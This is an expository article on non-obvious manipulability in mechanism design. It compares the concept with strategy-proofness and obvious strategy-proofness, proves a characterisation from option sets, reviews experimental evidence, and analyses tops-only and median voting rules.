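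The version with a single $x$ seems closest to the idea behind the test. It never distinguishes between identical option sets, because $x$ would then have to be worse than itself, and it detects when a lie removes the risk of getting nothing. A comparison of infima misses this because the lie may still bring an amount arbitrarily close to nothing.

Comparing infima of utilities can also make the result depend on the choice of utility function. Suppose a person's utility is $x$ for every positive amount $x$ but $-1$ for receiving nothing. She ranks the amounts as before, yet the infimum is now $-1$ for $[0, 1]$ and still 0 for $(0, 1]$, so the lie becomes obvious.

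Papers with infinite outcome sets have nonetheless mostly used infima. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, compare the infima of utilities for the worst case and the suprema, or least upper bounds, for the best case. In cake-cutting, people divide a single good whose parts they value differently. In one procedure they study, two people each mark the point that divides the cake into two parts they value equally. The procedure then cuts the cake midway between the marks and gives each person the side with her own mark. Suppose one person's mark is in the middle. As the other mark approaches the left edge, her piece approaches three quarters of the cake's length. The other mark can't be at the edge itself, because the part to its left must be worth half the cake to the person who made it, so her utility has a supremum that no outcome reaches.

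In *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, Kurashita and Sakai (2026) follow Ortega and Segal-Halevi in a setting where people may receive an object and pay money for it. They define a report's worst case without using utilities, as the best combination of object and payment that is no better than any outcome the report could lead to. They note that Troyan and Morrill assumed a finite set of outcomes, and that their own main results would be the same if they used minima and maxima.

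These versions all agree if the option sets are closed and bounded and the preference is continuous, since every option set then has a worst and a best member. If an option set is open at one end, the versions can differ, so readers need to check which version of NOM a theorem uses.

### Strategy-proofness and obvious strategy-proofness

Strategy-proofness and NOM compare the same outcomes but pair them differently. Let $P_{-i}$ be the others' reports when person $i$ tells the truth and $Q_{-i}$ their reports when she lies. Each condition in the table below requires

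$$f(P_i, P_{-i}) \; R_i \; f(P'_i, Q_{-i})$$

for every person, every true preference $P_i$ and every lie $P'_i$, but for different combinations of $P_{-i}$ and $Q_{-i}$. The set of outcomes is finite.

| Condition | When the comparison must hold |
|---|---|
| Obvious strategy-proofness, if everyone reports at once | for every $P_{-i}$ and every $Q_{-i}$ |
| Strategy-proofness | for every $P_{-i}$, with $Q_{-i} = P_{-i}$ |
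| NOM-worst | for every $P_{-i}$ and at least one $Q_{-i}$ |
| NOM-best | for every $Q_{-i}$ and at least one $P_{-i}$ |

A strategy-proof rule satisfies NOM, as the table shows. Under such a rule, the truth is at least as good as the lie whenever the others' reports are the same, so one can choose $Q_{-i} = P_{-i}$ for NOM-worst and $P_{-i} = Q_{-i}$ for NOM-best. The converse fails, as the three-voter election shows. The same freedom to choose the others' reports also lets the perverse rule, which elects the candidate with fewer votes, pass. Ikeda's worst-case strategy-proofness restricts this freedom and lies between strategy-proofness and NOM-worst.

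Obvious strategy-proofness is stronger than strategy-proofness. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) introduced it to explain why people find some strategy-proof procedures easier to understand than others. It requires the worst outcome of the truth to be at least as good as the best outcome of any lie. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) describes this as requiring that a person who is pessimistic about the truth and optimistic about the lie still has an incentive to be truthful. NOM requires much less, because it compares worst outcomes with worst outcomes and best with best.

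Li's definition applies to procedures with several steps. It compares the two strategies at the earliest points where they call for different actions, given what has already happened. Two procedures can therefore have the same outcomes even though only one meets the definition. Suppose an object is worth \$10 to a bidder. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is always optimal, but a bid of \$10 might lose, while a bid of \$11 might win at a price well below \$10. The best outcome of the lie is better than the worst outcome of the truth, so the auction is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof.

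In an ascending auction, the price rises in public and bidders decide when to drop out. While the price is below \$10, dropping out gives the bidder nothing, and staying in with a plan to leave at \$10 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price is above \$10, leaving gives her nothing, and staying in gives her nothing at best. At each point, the worst outcome of the right decision is at least as good as the best outcome of the wrong one, so the auction is obviously strategy-proof.

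Even a dictatorship fails Li's condition if everyone votes at the same time. Any alternative can win whatever a non-dictator reports, so her best outcome from lying is her favourite and her worst outcome from telling the truth is her last choice. If only the dictator votes, the condition holds, because she gets her favourite by telling the truth and nobody else has a decision to make.

When Ortega and Segal-Halevi extend NOM to procedures with several steps, it also becomes sensitive to the procedure. They compare two ways of dividing a cake between two people. In the moving-knife procedure, a knife moves across the cake from left to right until someone stops it and takes the piece to its left. In the procedure they call leftmost leaves, both people mark the cake at the same time, and whoever marks further left takes the piece up to that mark. A truthful person stops the knife, or marks the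 cake, where the left piece is worth half the cake to her. Truthful people receive the same pieces under both procedures.

When the knife reaches a person's halfway point, however, she knows that stopping it will give her exactly half the value. If she waits, she could get a larger piece, because the other person may not stop the knife for some time. Waiting improves her best case, so the moving knife is obviously manipulable. Under leftmost leaves, she has to make her mark before she learns anything about the other person. A truthful mark guarantees her half the value, and it might leave her with almost the whole cake if the other mark is very close to the left edge. No lie improves her worst case or her best case.

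### Earlier worst-case conditions

The worst-case half of the definition has a longer history than the best-case half. Moulin (1981), in *Prudence versus sophistication in voting strategy*, contrasted prudent voters, who choose a strategy by its worst outcome, with sophisticated ones. In 1982, Salvador Barberà and Bhaskar Dutta also studied voters who judge strategies by their worst outcomes. Arribillaga and colleagues cite both works as earlier models of voters with limited information.

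The closest forerunner of NOM comes from cake-cutting. In 2006, Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler proposed a condition that later papers call maximin strategy-proofness. They assumed that people try to maximise the value of the piece they can guarantee themselves, and lie only if lying guarantees them a more valuable piece. Ortega and Segal-Halevi point out that this condition is the worst-case half of NOM. Arribillaga and Bonifacio's condition for division problems also has no best-case half, so they treat it as equivalent to maximin strategy-proofness.

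The best-case half of the test makes a difference in cut-and-choose, where one person cuts the cake and the other picks a piece. If the cutter divides the cake into two pieces she values equally, she receives half the value whatever the other person does. Any other cut might leave her with the less valuable piece, so cutting truthfully gives her the best possible guarantee and satisfies the maximin condition. Ortega and Segal-Halevi consider a cutter whose truthful cut is in the middle. If she cuts at 0.4 of the cake's length instead, the right-hand piece is worth 0.75 of the cake's value to her, and she gets it if the other person chooses the left-hand piece. The lie improves her best case from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes cut-and-choose obviously manipulable, even though the same cut could leave her with only 0.25.

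Chen and colleagues called the maximin condition "strikingly weak" in 2013. Ortega and Segal-Halevi agree that a very large class of procedures satisfies it, but they find that most of the classical procedures that guarantee each of $n$ people a share worth $1/n$ of the cake fail NOM. The added best-case comparison therefore excludes many procedures that the older condition allows, at least in cake-cutting. Troyan and Morrill also proved that the two comparisons together identify exactly the manipulations that a person can recognise as profitable without reasoning through the others' reports case by case.

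## What an agent can recognise from option sets alone

Troyan and Morrill's theorem is about a person who knows which outcomes each of her reports can lead to, but not which reports by the others lead to which outcome. Li had already used such a person to explain obvious strategy-proofness. In Li's example, someone who prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $D$ chooses between left and right. Depending on what another person does, left leads to $A$ or $C$, and right leads to $B$ or $D$. In one situation, the other person's move leaves her a choice between $A$ and $B$ or between $C$ and $D$, so left is always better. In another, it leaves her a choice between $A$ and $D$ or between $C$ and $B$, and right is better when the choice is between $C$ and $B$. Someone who knows only the sets $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, D\}$ can't tell these situations apart.

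*Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) repeats a real-world example from the original paper. A neighbourhood group of parents may not understand how a school district assigns places, but may have recorded the preferences families submitted and the schools they got.

### Why the test compares extremes

A person needs probabilities for the others' reports to choose the report with the best average outcome. Some weaker versions of strategy-proofness assume such probabilities. Bayesian incentive compatibility, for example, requires reporting the truth to be best on average, given a person's beliefs about the others' preferences. Troyan considers it an advantage of NOM that it needs no such beliefs, and suggests that best and worst cases are particularly salient. Ortega and Segal-Halevi add that comparing these cases takes less effort than comparing expected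 values.

One could still average the members of an option set without probabilities, by giving each the same weight. But this average can be higher for a lie that never helps. Suppose a person could get 0, 1 or 10 euros if she tells the truth, and 0, 9 or 10 if she lies. Here are two rules with these option sets, shown for four lists of reports by the others.

| The others' reports | Rule A, truth | Rule A, lie | Rule B, truth | Rule B, lie |
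|---|---|---|---|---|
| list 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| list 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| list 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| list 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The truthful option set has a mean of about 3.67 euros and a median of 1 euro, while the lie's option set has a mean of about 6.33 euros and a median of 9 euros. Both comparisons favour the lie. Under rule A, the lie helps against three of the four lists. Under rule B, it never helps and costs her one euro against lists 2 and 3. An agent who knows only the option sets can't tell which rule she faces.

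If a lie has a better worst case or a better best case than the truth, it must help against some list, however the outcomes are paired. If the lie's worst outcome were 2 euros, it would help against any list for which the truth yields 0. If the lie could yield 11 euros, it would help against the list that produces 11, because the truth never yields more than 10.

### The theorem for one person

Arribillaga and colleagues state the theorem for coalitions, but the version below is for a single person. Two rules $f$ and $g$ are indistinguishable for person $i$ if $O^f(P_i) = O^g(P_i)$ for every report $P_i$, where the superscript names the rule. With three voters and two candidates, majority voting and the rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes are indistinguishable for each voter.

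*Suppose there are at least two people and at least three alternatives, and every ranking is allowed. A misreport $P'_i$ is an obvious manipulation under $f$ for a person with true preference $P_i$ if and only if, for every rule $g$ that is indistinguishable from $f$, there is a list $Q_{-i}$ such that*

$$g(P'_i, Q_{-i}) \; P_i \; g(P_i, Q_{-i}).$$

The list $Q_{-i}$ may depend on $g$. The person can therefore be sure that the lie helps somewhere without knowing where.

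To prove the theorem, let $T$ be the truthful option set $O^f(P_i)$ and $L$ the lie's option set $O^f(P'_i)$. According to $P_i$, let $w_T$ and $b_T$ be the worst and best members of $T$, and $w_L$ and $b_L$ those of $L$.

Suppose first that the manipulation is obvious, and let $g$ be any rule that is indistinguishable from $f$. A lie with a better worst case helps against any list for which the truth produces $w_T$, and a lie with a better best case helps against any list for which the lie produces $b_L$. Since $g$ has the same option sets as $f$, both kinds of list exist under $g$, so the lie helps against at least one list.

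Now suppose the lie is not an obvious manipulation. Then $w_L$ is no better than $w_T$, and so no better than any truthful outcome. Likewise, $b_T$ is at least as good as $b_L$, and so at least as good as any outcome of the lie. We can therefore build a rule $g$ that pairs each truthful outcome with $w_L$ and each outcome of the lie with $b_T$.

| The others' reports | Truth under $g$ | Lie under $g$ |
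|---|---|---|
| a separate list for each $x$ in $T$ | $x$ | $w_L$ |
| a separate list for each $y$ in $L$ | $b_T$ | $y$ |
| every remaining list | $b_T$ | $w_L$ |

Let $g$ choose the same outcome as $f$ if person $i$ submits any other report. The truth column contains exactly the members of $T$ and the lie column exactly the members of $L$, so $g$ is indistinguishable from $f$. But the lie is no better than the truth in any row.

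The construction needs a different list for each member of $T$ and each member of $L$, so with $m$ alternatives it may need as many as $2m$ lists. A single other voter can submit $m!$ rankings, which is enough when $m$ is at least 3, because then $m! \geq 2m$. With two alternatives and one other voter, there are only two lists, but the construction may need four. The theorem still holds in this case, because the same list can be used for a member of $T$ and a member of $L$. For example, if both option sets are $\{x, y\}$, $g$ can choose $x$ for one list and $y$ for the other, whatever person $i$ reports. The version that Doi and colleagues prove for general mechanisms also covers two alternatives.

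In the plurality election with three voters, the voter who ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last has the option set $\{a, b, c\}$ whether she reports truthfully or puts $b$ at the top, so $w_L$ is $a$ and $b_T$ is $c$. To define the new rule, the construction uses six of the 36 pairs of rankings that the others might submit. Against these six, in order, the truth now produces $a, b, c, c, c, c$ and the lie produces $a, a, a, a, b, c$. Against the other 30, the truth produces $c$ and the lie produces $a$. The lie helps her against 8 pairs under plurality, but under the new rule it helps against none and hurts against 34.

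Nobody would propose the new rule for an actual election, and most voters could exclude it with a little general knowledge. With two candidates, for example, a voter who knows that extra votes never hurt a candidate can distinguish majority voting from the rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes. The theorem assumes that she knows only the rule's option sets. Someone who knows more may recognise manipulations that the test does not count as obvious.

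### What the person knows and does not know

The person in the theorem knows nothing about the others' reports but knows each of her own option sets exactly. The second assumption is also demanding, because the parents' records show only outcomes that have occurred, and a rare outcome may be missing. Suppose that 36 lists of reports are equally likely and only one of them leads a truthful family to its worst school. A record of 20 independent cases would then miss this outcome with probability $(35/36)^{20}$, or about 57%. Parents whose record missed it would think telling the truth safer than it is, and might not notice that a lie improves the worst case. The records also show how often each outcome occurred, which is information the person in the theorem cannot use.

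A profitable lie only has to help against one list, so it may be a bad choice on average. In the two-voter plurality election, the voter who ranks $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last has an obvious manipulation, which is to vote for $a$. Suppose $c$ is worth 10 to her, $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth 0, and the other voter is equally likely to vote for each candidate. Voting truthfully gives her 4 on average, while voting for $a$ gives her 2.

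The voter can also see that voting truthfully sometimes gives her a better outcome than lying, because only a vote for $c$ can elect her favourite. Her option sets give her reasons both to lie and to be truthful, and we cannot predict from the theorem which she will follow.

Another approach is to check whether a lie is at least as good as the truth against every list and better against some. Arribillaga and colleagues trace this condition to 2011 work by Conitzer and others, who compared the two only against the lists that the voter considers possible. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, call such lies dominating manipulations and remark that, if voters have no information, immunity to these lies is weaker than NOM.

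In general, neither property implies the other. The rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes satisfies NOM, but voting for the less preferred candidate is a dominating manipulation. In the two-voter plurality election, the obvious manipulation is not dominating because it can prevent the voter's favourite from winning. A voter needs to compare outcomes list by list to find a dominating manipulation, but she can find an obvious one from option sets alone.

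### Polls and past results

Voters often have information about other voters, for example from opinion polls or earlier elections. Arribillaga and colleagues mention several studies of voters who respond to polls or other partial information. Such information rules out some lists of reports, so it can shrink the option sets.

In the three-voter election, suppose the voter who ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last learns from a poll that neither of the others will vote for $c$ and at least one will vote for $b$. If she votes for $c$, the winner may be $a$ or $b$, whereas $b$ is certain to win if she votes for $b$. The poll makes the manipulation obvious, although the rule satisfies NOM when voters know nothing about each other.

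She might learn only that neither of the others will vote for $c$ from a vaguer poll. Both reports then have the option set $\{a, b\}$, so the manipulation is still not obvious. But voting for $b$ can no longer hurt her, and it helps if the others split their votes between $a$ and $b$. Most voters would probably see this, so the test misses a manipulation that matters in practice.

One can reply that NOM is a minimum standard. If a rule fails it, a person can find a lie that helps in some case even if she knows nothing about the others, so secret ballots do not hide the opportunity. That seems a good reason to worry about rules that fail. Passing is less reassuring, because NOM may stop protecting against manipulation as soon as voters learn something about the others, while strategy-proofness protects however much they know. Doi and colleagues describe an intermediate approach by Demoor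 and others, who study housing markets in which a person knows the reports of the other members of her group.

### Evidence on behaviour

No experiment seems to test directly whether people use obvious manipulations more often than non-obvious ones. Such a test would compare two manipulable rules, only one of which satisfies NOM, under otherwise similar conditions. The closest evidence concerns either the limits of people's reasoning or rules without obvious manipulations.

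Li ran a laboratory experiment to test the idea that people have trouble reasoning case by case. It compared three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in each pair were strategy-proof and had the same outcomes in theory, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, participants played the best strategy significantly more often under the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

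Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the auction part of the experiment and added intermediate formats between the sealed-bid and the ascending auction. Bidding step by step, which makes the best strategy obvious in Li's theory, had no significant effect of its own. Seeing a rising price clock and learning when others dropped out did have significant effects. People may therefore do better in ascending auctions for reasons other than the one in the theory. None of these auctions can be manipulated, so the results don't show how people respond when a manipulation is available.

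Two school-choice experiments come closer. Both compare deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof way to assign school places, with efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which can give students better places but is manipulable, though not obviously. In *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024), participants played 20 rounds with full information about the market. They reported truthfully 67% of the time under the manipulable mechanism and only 44% under the strategy-proof one. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may default to telling the truth when a mechanism is hard to manipulate successfully. This explanation fits the idea behind NOM, but the participants were far better informed than the agent in the theorem.

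In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) did not find the same difference. They assigned 324 parents to one of three mechanisms. One was the rank-minimising mechanism, which makes the average rank of the assigned schools as good as possible and which Troyan proved to be not obviously manipulable. Groups of 18 parents competed for 18 places at seven schools. Each parent submitted one ranking and could earn £55 for a place at her top school and £2 for a place at her last choice. Parents knew their own priority at each school and how many others ranked it first, but not the others' full preferences.

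| Mechanism | Manipulable? | Truthful parents |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | no | 26% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | yes, not obviously | 29% |
| Rank-minimising | yes, not obviously | 23% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Confusion about the instructions probably doesn't explain the low rates, since 88% of participants passed comprehension quizzes. Misreports raised a participant's payoff only under the rank-minimising mechanism, and only in 6% of cases. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful under all three mechanisms. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance they also tended to get worse places, though the statistical support varied with the measure of ability.

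These results fit the prediction that a mechanism without obvious manipulations needn't produce more lying than a strategy-proof one. But they do not support the stronger idea that people tell the truth unless they can recognise a profitable lie. About three quarters of the parents misreported under deferred acceptance, where no lie is profitable. Doctors applying for hospital training posts in the United States face a similar mechanism. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Li cites a survey in which 17% of applicants said they had submitted an untruthful ranking, and an experiment with recent participants, who could earn money, in which 23% submitted one.

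Earlier school-choice experiments found much more misreporting under the obviously manipulable Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, so that comparison can't separate the effect of obvious manipulations from the effect of manipulations in general.

### Mechanisms with several steps

The theorem covers mechanisms in which everyone reports at once. If a mechanism asks its questions one after another, a person may learn something about the others before she answers, which changes the outcomes she has to compare. By the revelation principle, a strategy-proof mechanism in which everyone reports at once can still do whatever a strategy-proof mechanism with several steps can do. The principle fails for obvious strategy-proofness, as the ascending auction shows, and Troyan and Morrill left open whether it holds for NOM.

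Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Extensive-Form Mechanisms*, gave a partial answer for mechanisms with payments. They require that, each time the mechanism asks a person a question, the worst case after a truthful answer is at least as good as the worst case after a false one, and likewise for the best cases. They proved the revelation principle in two settings and left others open. In the first, each person's private information is a single number, such as the value of one unit of a good. In the second, there are two people, one of whom has only two possible types, where a type is everything a person knows privately about her own preferences.

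When each person's value is a single number, the proof starts from the amounts of the good that a person might receive after signalling each possible value. Suitable payments exist if and only if, at every question, one can pick one of these amounts for each value so that the amounts never fall as the value rises. Suppose that, at a late question, a low value can lead only to 0 units and a high value only to 1 unit, so the picks are 0 and 1. If the mechanism asks the same question at the start, the person knows less about the others, so each value may lead to either amount, and the picks 0 and 1 are still available. Moving questions to the start can only add possible amounts, so a designer can move them all there and suitable payments will still exist.

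A simpler argument seems to establish the principle for every kind of preference, provided that each person answers all questions as some fixed type would. For any particular lie and any list of the others' types, either the lie and the truth lead to the same outcome, or there is a first question at which they call for different answers. We can therefore group the lists by that question. Within each group, the truth has at least as good a worst case as the lie. The overall worst case is the worst of the groups' worst cases, so the same holds overall. The same reasoning applies to best cases. The mechanism therefore still satisfies NOM if everyone reports at once and the outcomes and payments stay the same.

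The reverse is not true, because splitting a mechanism into steps can create obvious manipulations, as it does in the moving-knife procedure for dividing a cake. A designer who wants only NOM therefore does not need a multi-step procedure, but obvious strategy-proofness may require one.

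## Voting rules that look only at first choices

Plurality and the median rule are tops-only, meaning they use only each voter's first choice. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2024) determines which tops-only rules satisfy NOM on the universal domain. Whether a rule does depends on which alternatives a single voter can prevent from winning.

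### Strong vetoes

A voter vetoes an alternative $x$ with a report if $x$ is not in that report's option set, so $x$ loses whatever the other voters do. Her veto of $x$ is strong if the option set of each of her possible reports contains $x$ exactly when that report ranks $x$ first.

*An onto, tops-only rule satisfies NOM if and only if every veto is strong.*

This explains why plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is obviously manipulable with two voters but not with three or more. With two voters, voter 1 can veto $b$ by voting for $a$, but her veto is not strong because $b$ can still win if she votes for $c$. With three or more, no voter can veto a candidate, because the others can elect any candidate by all voting for it.

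To prove the theorem, suppose first that voter $i$ can veto $x$ with a report $P'_i$, but that her veto is not strong. We show that some report with a first choice $y \neq x$ leaves $x$ open. Suppose there is no such report. Then the veto can fail to be strong only because a report with $x$ at the top excludes $x$. Since the rule is tops-only, every report with $x$ at the top excludes it. But the rule is onto, so $x$ wins at some profile, and voter $i$ must report a different first choice there. That report leaves $x$ open, which contradicts our assumption.

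Now suppose voter $i$ truly ranks $y$ first and $x$ last. Her lower rankings do not affect the outcome, so her truthful report has the same option set as any other report that ranks $y$ first. That set contains $x$, her worst outcome. If she reports $P'_i$ instead, $x$ cannot win, so her worst case improves. The lie is therefore an obvious manipulation.

For the other direction, suppose that every veto is strong. Let $V_i$ be the set of alternatives that voter $i$ can veto with some report, and write $t(P_i)$ for the first choice in $P_i$. Alternatives outside $V_i$ are open whatever she reports, and those in $V_i$ are open only if she names them. Her option sets are therefore

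$$O(P_i) = (X \setminus V_i) \cup \{t(P_i)\}.$$

If she tells the truth, her favourite is always possible, so no lie can improve her best case. No lie can improve her worst case either, because every alternative in $X \setminus V_i$ is possible whether or not she lies, and her vote adds at most the alternative she names. Adding her favourite cannot make the worst case worse, but adding another alternative may.

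The first half of the proof always produces a lie that improves the worst case, so NOM-worst implies NOM-best for tops-only rules. Arribillaga and Bonifacio also conclude that every obvious manipulation of a tops-only rule improves the worst case, but the following rule for two voters is a counterexample.

| | Voter 2 names $a$ | Voter 2 names $b$ | Voter 2 names $c$ | Option set of voter 1's report |
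|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 names $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $c$ | $\{b, c\}$ |
| Voter 1 names $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $c$ | $\{a, c\}$ |
| Voter 1 names $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $\{a, b, c\}$ |

If voter 1 ranks the candidates $a$, $b$, $c$, naming $b$ improves her best case from $b$ to $a$ and leaves her worst case at $c$. The theorem guarantees that the rule also has a worst-case obvious manipulation, but possibly for a different preference. Here a voter who ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$ has such a manipulation, because naming $b$ improves her worst case from $b$ to $c$.

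Regret-free truth-telling, another weakening of strategy-proofness, requires that a voter who has seen the winner never finds a report that would have been at least as good as the truth against all the ballots consistent with that winner, and better against some. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, proved that a tops-only rule with this property is strategy-proof, so the weakening admits no additional tops-only rules. Placing an alternative last in the true ranking again shows why. If a lie ever helps a voter, it also helps a voter with the same first choice who ranks the truthful winner last. She gets the same winner by telling the truth, because the rule looks only at first choices. Once she has seen that winner, she knows that no other report could have done worse and that the lie could have done better, so she regrets telling the truth.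 NOM, however, allows some manipulable tops-only rules and excludes others.

### Rules with many vetoes or few

The absence of vetoes is sufficient for NOM but not necessary. Under the status quo rule, which keeps $a$ unless all voters name the same other alternative, each voter can veto everything except $a$. These vetoes are all strong, because an alternative other than $a$ can win only if every voter names it, so the rule satisfies NOM.

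The rule is still manipulable. Suppose a voter ranks $x$ first, $y$ second and $a$ last, and all the others name $y$. The outcome is $a$ if she is truthful and $y$ if she names $y$. She cannot recognise this opportunity from her option sets, which are $\{a, x\}$ if she is truthful and $\{a, y\}$ if she names $y$. The worst case is $a$ either way, and lying lowers the best case from $x$ to $y$.

The status quo rule is also inefficient. If one voter ranks $x, y, a$ and another ranks $y, x, a$, the outcome is $a$, although both prefer $x$ to $a$. Requiring efficiency restricts vetoes much further. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that an efficient tops-only rule satisfies NOM if and only if all vetoes are strong and either at most one voter has vetoes or all vetoes are against the same alternative.

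To see why, suppose that voter $i$ can strongly veto $x$ and a different voter $j$ can strongly veto a different alternative $y$. Let voter $i$ rank $y$ first and $x$ second, and let everyone else rank $x$ first and $y$ second. An efficient rule must choose $x$ or $y$. But voter $i$ excludes $x$ by not ranking it first, and voter $j$ excludes $y$ in the same way.

A dictator is an extreme example of a single voter with vetoes, since she excludes everything she does not name. A rule can also pass this way without having a dictator. Suppose a committee has a chair and two other members, and the chair's first choice wins unless both others name $a$. The chair has a strong veto over everything except $a$, and the other two have no vetoes.

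Suppose three members of a club choose among $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $c$ is to dissolve the club. If all three name $c$, it wins. Otherwise the winner is whichever of $a$ and $b$ more members name, with ties going to $a$. Each member has a strong veto over $c$ and no other veto, so the rule satisfies NOM. An efficient rule that treats all voters alike can satisfy NOM only if no voter has a veto or if, as in the club, every voter has a strong veto over the same single alternative.

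### Median voter schemes

The median rule is one of the median voter schemes that Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterised. Let the alternatives be the whole numbers from $a$ to $b$. A median voter scheme adds $n-1$ fixed ballots $\alpha_1 \leq \dots \leq \alpha_{n-1}$ to the first choices of the $n$ voters and selects the median of all $2n-1$ numbers:

$$f(P) = \operatorname{med}\{t(P_1), \dots, t(P_n), \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}\}.$$

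If $n$ is odd and half of the fixed ballots are at each end, they cancel out and the outcome is the ordinary median of the first choices. If all the fixed ballots are at $a$, the smallest first choice wins. When all preferences are single-peaked, median voter schemes are exactly the onto, tops-only rules that are strategy-proof and treat all voters alike. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) extended Moulin's results to any set of alternatives on the real line, including finite sets like this one.

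Real preferences are not always single-peaked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined whether actual elections fit single-peakedness or similar restrictions, and all but two of those that did came from one dataset of boxing rankings, in which the votes were very similar. This standard is strict, since a single unusual ballot can be enough to violate it. But strategy-proofness is equally strict, and a designer who relies on single-peakedness has reason to ask what protection remains if some voters have other preferences.

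Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, approached this question by finding the largest sets of preferences on which such schemes remain strategy-proof. These sets satisfy a qualified form of single-peakedness that depends on how a scheme distributes power among the voters. Arribillaga and Bonifacio instead allow every preference and ask which schemes satisfy NOM. A median voter scheme passes if and only if

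$$\alpha_1 \in \{a, a+1\} \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha_{n-1} \in \{b-1, b\}.$$

The lowest fixed ballot must therefore be within one step of the bottom, and the highest within one step of the top.

We can derive this condition by computing a voter's option sets. Suppose she names $t$. Another alternative $x$ has its best chance of winning when all the other $n-1$ voters name it. The remaining $n$ numbers are $t$ and the fixed ballots. If all of them are above $x$, they form a majority of the $2n-1$ numbers, so the median is above $x$ whatever the others report. Similarly, if all of them are below $x$, the median is below $x$. In every other case, $x$ is the median when the others name it. The option set therefore consists of all alternatives from the smaller of $t$ and $\alpha_1$ to the larger of $t$ and $\alpha_{n-1}$.

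A voter can thus veto exactly the alternatives below $\alpha_1$ and above $\alpha_{n-1}$. A veto of $a$ is strong because $a$ is open only if she names it, but a veto of any other $x$ below $\alpha_1$ is not, because naming $a$ leaves $x$ open. The same reasoning applies at the top, so the scheme passes only if voters can veto nothing except $a$ and $b$.

The table shows four schemes for three voters and the alternatives 1 to 5.

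| Fixed ballots | She names 1 | She names 3 | She names 5 | NOM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (ordinary median) | $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ | $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ | $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ | yes |
| 2 and 4 | $\{1,2,3,4\}$ | $\{2,3,4\}$ | $\{2,3,4,5\}$ | yes |
| 3 and 3 | $\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{3\}$ | $\{3,4,5\}$ | no |
| 1 and 1 (smallest first choice) | $\{1\}$ | $\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ | no |

Suppose the numbers are kilometres of tram line and the line reaches the hospital only at kilometre 5. One voter wants the full line. A line that stops short of the hospital is useless to her, so in that case she wants it to cost as little as possible. Her ranking is $5, 1, 2, 3, 4$, which is not single-peaked. With both fixed ballots at 3, a truthful vote for 5 can lead to 3, 4 or 5 kilometres. If she names 3 instead, three of the five numbers are 3, so the outcome must be 3. She prefers 3 to 4, so the lie improves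 her worst case and is an obvious manipulation, even though she loses the full line by lying if both other voters name 5.

With fixed ballots at 2 and 4, the same voter has no such lie. Whatever she reports, the others can bring about 2, 3 or 4, so she can't rule out 4.

The tolerance of one step at each end exists only because the alternatives are separate points. If they form a continuous interval, and preferences are continuous with a unique best point, a median voter scheme satisfies NOM only when $\alpha_1 = a$ and $\alpha_{n-1} = b$. If $\alpha_1$ were above $a$, a voter could exclude the points between them by naming $\alpha_1$ but would leave them open by naming $a$. For example, suppose a tax rate must be between 0 and 50 per cent, with one fixed ballot at 1 per cent, none lower, and at least one at 50. The scheme satisfies NOM if rates must be whole percentages, but not if any rate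 in the range is allowed.

Generalised median voter schemes drop the requirement to treat all voters alike. They have a fixed ballot $p_S$ for every group of voters $S$, with $p_N = a$ for the group $N$ of all voters and $p_\varnothing = b$ for the empty group, and adding members to a group never raises its ballot. The outcome is the smallest $x$ for which some group $S$ has $p_S \leq x$ and all members' first choices are at most $x$. A non-dictatorial scheme of this kind satisfies NOM if and only if, for every voter $i$,

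$$p_{N \setminus \{i\}} \in \{a, a+1\} \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\{i\}} \in \{b-1, b\}.$$

The ballot $p_{N \setminus \{i\}}$ is the outcome when voter $i$ names $b$ and everyone else names $a$, and $p_{\{i\}}$ is the outcome when voter $i$ names $a$ and everyone else names $b$. The condition therefore requires that, whatever any one voter names, the others together can bring the outcome within one step of either end.

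### Voting by committees

In other elections voters choose a set of objects, such as the new fellows of a scientific society from a list of candidates. Each alternative is a subset of the list, and a voter's first choice is her favourite subset. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied rules that decide on each object separately. Every object has its own list of winning coalitions, and a winning coalition still wins if more voters join it. The rule selects an object if the voters whose favourite subsets contain it form a winning coalition. In the special case of voting by quota, the rule selects an object if at least a fixed number of voters include it in their favourite subsets.

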